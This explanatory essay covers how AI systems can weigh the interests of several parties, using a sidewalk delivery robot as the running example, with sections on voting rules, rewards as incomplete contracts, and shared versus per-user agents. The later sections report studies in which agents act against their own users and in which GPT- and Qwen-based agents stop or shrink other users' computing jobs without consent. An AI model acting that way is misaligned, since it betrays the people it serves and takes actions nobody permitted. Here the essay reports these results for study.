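A reward function can leave out the designer's column and still count repair costs. If the company passes those costs on in its prices, they belong in the customer's column, and a company that also keeps them in its own column counts them twice. With the designer as trustee, another run would beat the cycle lane only if higher prices lowered the customer's utility for the cycle lane by more than 8 points.

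Even as a trustee, the company has to cover its costs. Suppose this takes an average of 2 points per delivery. The best mix for the other two parties that meets this floor is 80% cycle lane and 20% slow run, which gives the company exactly 2. As an equal party in a weighted sum, the company would get 0 from the cycle lane, so it could do better as a trustee with a floor. An auditor could also check the floor against the company's accounts, which is harder to do with a weight.

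A company's promise to act as a trustee is weak evidence that it will. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that even AI developers with public-spirited missions must raise capital and obey the governments of the countries they work in. They think no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial machine for all humanity has an incentive to do so. Courts oversee trustees of money for this kind of reason, and a robot company acting as a trustee would need similar outside scrutiny.

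### Preferences or standards?

When residents give the fast run a 0, they may mean that they dislike meeting the robot, that they think it is bad for the neighbourhood as a whole, or that it doesn't meet their idea of "safe". Tan and colleagues argue that AI developers often confuse these kinds of answer. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. This doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write them, and it may be fairer to give the copyright holders a veto than to add up the users' answers.

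Gabriel raises a different worry, drawn from Amartya Sen, that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. If residents near the depot have given up hope of a quiet pavement, they might rate the fast run at 3 instead of 0. Its total would then rise from 16 to 19, and the robot would choose the fast run. The residents would get a worse robot because they had stopped expecting a better one. Their answers would be sincere, and no voting rule would reveal the problem.

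Tan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow standards that suit its role and that everyone affected has negotiated. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming other people. They accept that a learned reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade quality against cost. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't resolve their objection, because it assumes that a utility function can represent each person's preferences, which they doubt.

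The advantages they see are mostly practical. A machine can learn a limited set of rules more easily than everyone's preferences, and people without technical training can debate a rule. Self-interested companies might also accept standards that benefit all sides, whereas they have little reason to maximise everyone's welfare. But a standard may leave much undecided. If the town agrees that robots must keep to walking pace on the pavement, the fast run is ruled out, but the cycle lane, the slow run and the detour may all comply. The robot still needs a way to choose among them, and preferences are an obvious one.

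Gabriel also prefers principles to raw preferences, and his main concern is how to choose them fairly. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, he argues, so building it into machines would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He considers three ways to avoid this:

- **Overlapping consensus:** people with different beliefs accept the same principles for their own reasons, as many do with human rights.
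- **Veil of ignorance:** people choose principles through Rawls's thought experiment, without knowing who they would be.
- **Social choice:** people vote on principles or combine their views in some other way.

Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the meaning of these principles varied between documents, and the largest share of the documents came from companies. Rights against physical harm have wide support, but they don't determine which of two safe routes a delivery robot should take. Gabriel expects people behind a veil of ignorance to choose safety, probably some human control and perhaps priority for the worst-off. But Rawls arrived at maximin from much the same thought experiment that led Harsanyi to add up utilities, so it doesn't settle which rule the robot should use.

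Conitzer and colleagues start by noting that people with a say in how an AI system behaves will often disagree, so some rule has to settle the disagreement. This applies to principles as much as to individual choices. Suppose a town has three draft codes of conduct for robots, X, Y and Z, and 23 people rank them. The rankings below come from an example in their paper, with the options relabelled.

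| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Z wins under Borda count, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X. An instant runoff first removes Z, which has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head votes, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Ranked pairs breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, X's over Y, which makes Y the winner. All three rules have serious defenders, so the town would have to agree on a voting rule before choosing a code.

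Tan and colleagues offer a partial answer. Where people have not agreed, a machine could follow the rules they would have agreed to if they had bargained. This would avoid the need for actual negotiation, but a company could easily persuade itself that everyone would have agreed to its own plan. Tan and colleagues also count social choice among the tools their approach needs, so the two groups' positions are closer than they first appear. Agreed standards reduce the number of questions that need a vote, and a voting rule settles the rest.

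It also matters whether a rule combines people's preferences or moral principles, a distinction Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik draw in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. The Munich planner's cost function combines three moral principles, and a planner could balance these carefully even if its designers had consulted no one on the street.

### A reward as an incomplete contract

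Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function with an employment contract. Both specify what a robot or worker gets for each action, and both leave things out. Their example is a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The buyer doesn't expect to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't expect to owe any after a hurricane destroys the crop, but the promise covers neither case.

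Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in reward design and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

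Human contracts work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. In an example from AI safety research, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention vases, knowing that the employer would object to breaking it, that other employers might hear about it and that a court might order compensation. The worker might also feel ashamed of breaking it.

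The proposed remedy is a robot that predicts what the people around it would condemn and treats that as a penalty, rather than one that engineers program with a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. For example, the boxes might contain equipment for treating injured patients, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

For the delivery robot, the missing term might be one for funeral processions crossing the pavement. A human courier would wait. Suppose pushing through saves the robot time worth 3 points, and its reward subtracts 20 points for anything the neighbourhood would condemn. The robot should then wait whenever it estimates the chance of condemnation at more than 15%. The designer still has to choose the 20-point penalty, but that one penalty covers funerals, chalk drawings and many other things nobody listed.

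The approach needs norms that people share. Tesla and its Belgian critics disagree over whether a car should follow the posted limit or the speed of the surrounding traffic. Both are real norms, so even if a car learned what the community condemns, some people would condemn whichever norm it followed. Tan and colleagues add that many norms are oppressive. A judge can hear both parties to a contract and settle their disagreement about an implied term, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need legal institutions of their own.

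### One shared robot or one for each user

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree might have separate AI systems instead of forcing one compromise on everyone. For example, a customer in a hurry could use a different robot from a customer who had ordered soup. Tan and colleagues also see little downside to separate systems when each hardly affects anyone but its user.

Loyalty is another argument for separate systems. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns about AI agents that an online platform runs for its users. Such agents would have intimate information about each user, could steer people's choices through conversation, and could help the platform enforce its rules. A delivery company that ran one robot for everybody would be in a similar position to the platform.

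However, a separate agent may not serve its user's interests. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that could read a user's inbox and profile before recommending what to choose, and found that an agent can work against its user even when instructed to act in that user's best interest.

Separate agents can also harm people who don't have one. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) discusses a warning from economic theory that sellers may raise prices to recover what assistants save their users. If assistants help 50 of a car rental firm's 100 customers avoid a $10 fee, the firm loses $500. It can recover this by charging everyone $5 more, which leaves the customers with assistants $5 better off and the others $5 worse off.

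In physical space, an assistant can cause harm simply by getting in the way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. For example, a bystander who is equally likely to step in any of four directions, each leading to a different place, has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. If boxes block the way so that all four moves end in the same place, the bystander has 0 bits.

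A bystander counted as losing empowerment if their total was lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, this happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and changing the objective made a large difference even on the same grids.

Their definition counts any loss, however small, so these percentages measure how often bystanders lose, not how much. The simulated bystanders also followed fixed policies and couldn't complain or adapt. Yang and colleagues mention the alternative of adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with a weight $\lambda$, which would be a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi defended. They didn't study it, because they wanted to know what happens when an assistant serves only one person.

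### When every user has an agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found in *Worse Together* that giving each user an agent can make the whole group worse off. They simulated four situations in which users with different goals shared something limited: researchers shared a computing budget, programmers a queue for adding code before a release, patients a clinic's calendar, and groups of people a food order or a booking. Either one language-model agent served everybody, or each user had an agent that could message the others.

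The single agent did better in all four. The table gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5, in three of them. The clinic figure is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good. The other two figures are shares of the best achievable value.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
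| Release queue | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met such requests about twice as often as the separate agents. Here separate agents were worse for the individual as well as the group, which weakens the idea that a personal agent at least serves its own user well.

In larger groups, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message reached it before it paid in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent. These runs usually scored higher, so the total value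 did not show how some users fared.

Extra instructions removed much of the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents instructions that included booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives, success with Claude Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%. The single agent reached 84%, but without those instructions. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value put groups of four and eight ahead of the single agent, but not groups of sixteen. In the group orders, stopping agents from paying until they had read their messages helped a lot.

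These were software tasks, and delivery robots on a pavement might coordinate better or worse. The results still suggest how to divide the work. A personal agent is well placed to tell the delivery system what its user wants, and it can decide things that affect hardly anyone else, such as where to leave the food. A shared system is better placed to choose the route, because robots that each serve their own user compete for the same space on the pavement. Residents who never order food have no agent unless a council or a residents' group provides one.

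The separate agents did best in the release queue when everyone knew the release manager's order of priority. When they also had a lead agent and an instruction to drop the last item, they reached 97% of the best achievable value. The release manager had already decided whose work came first, but nobody has that role on a street, so a council or some other body that answers to the public would have to set the order for delivery robots.
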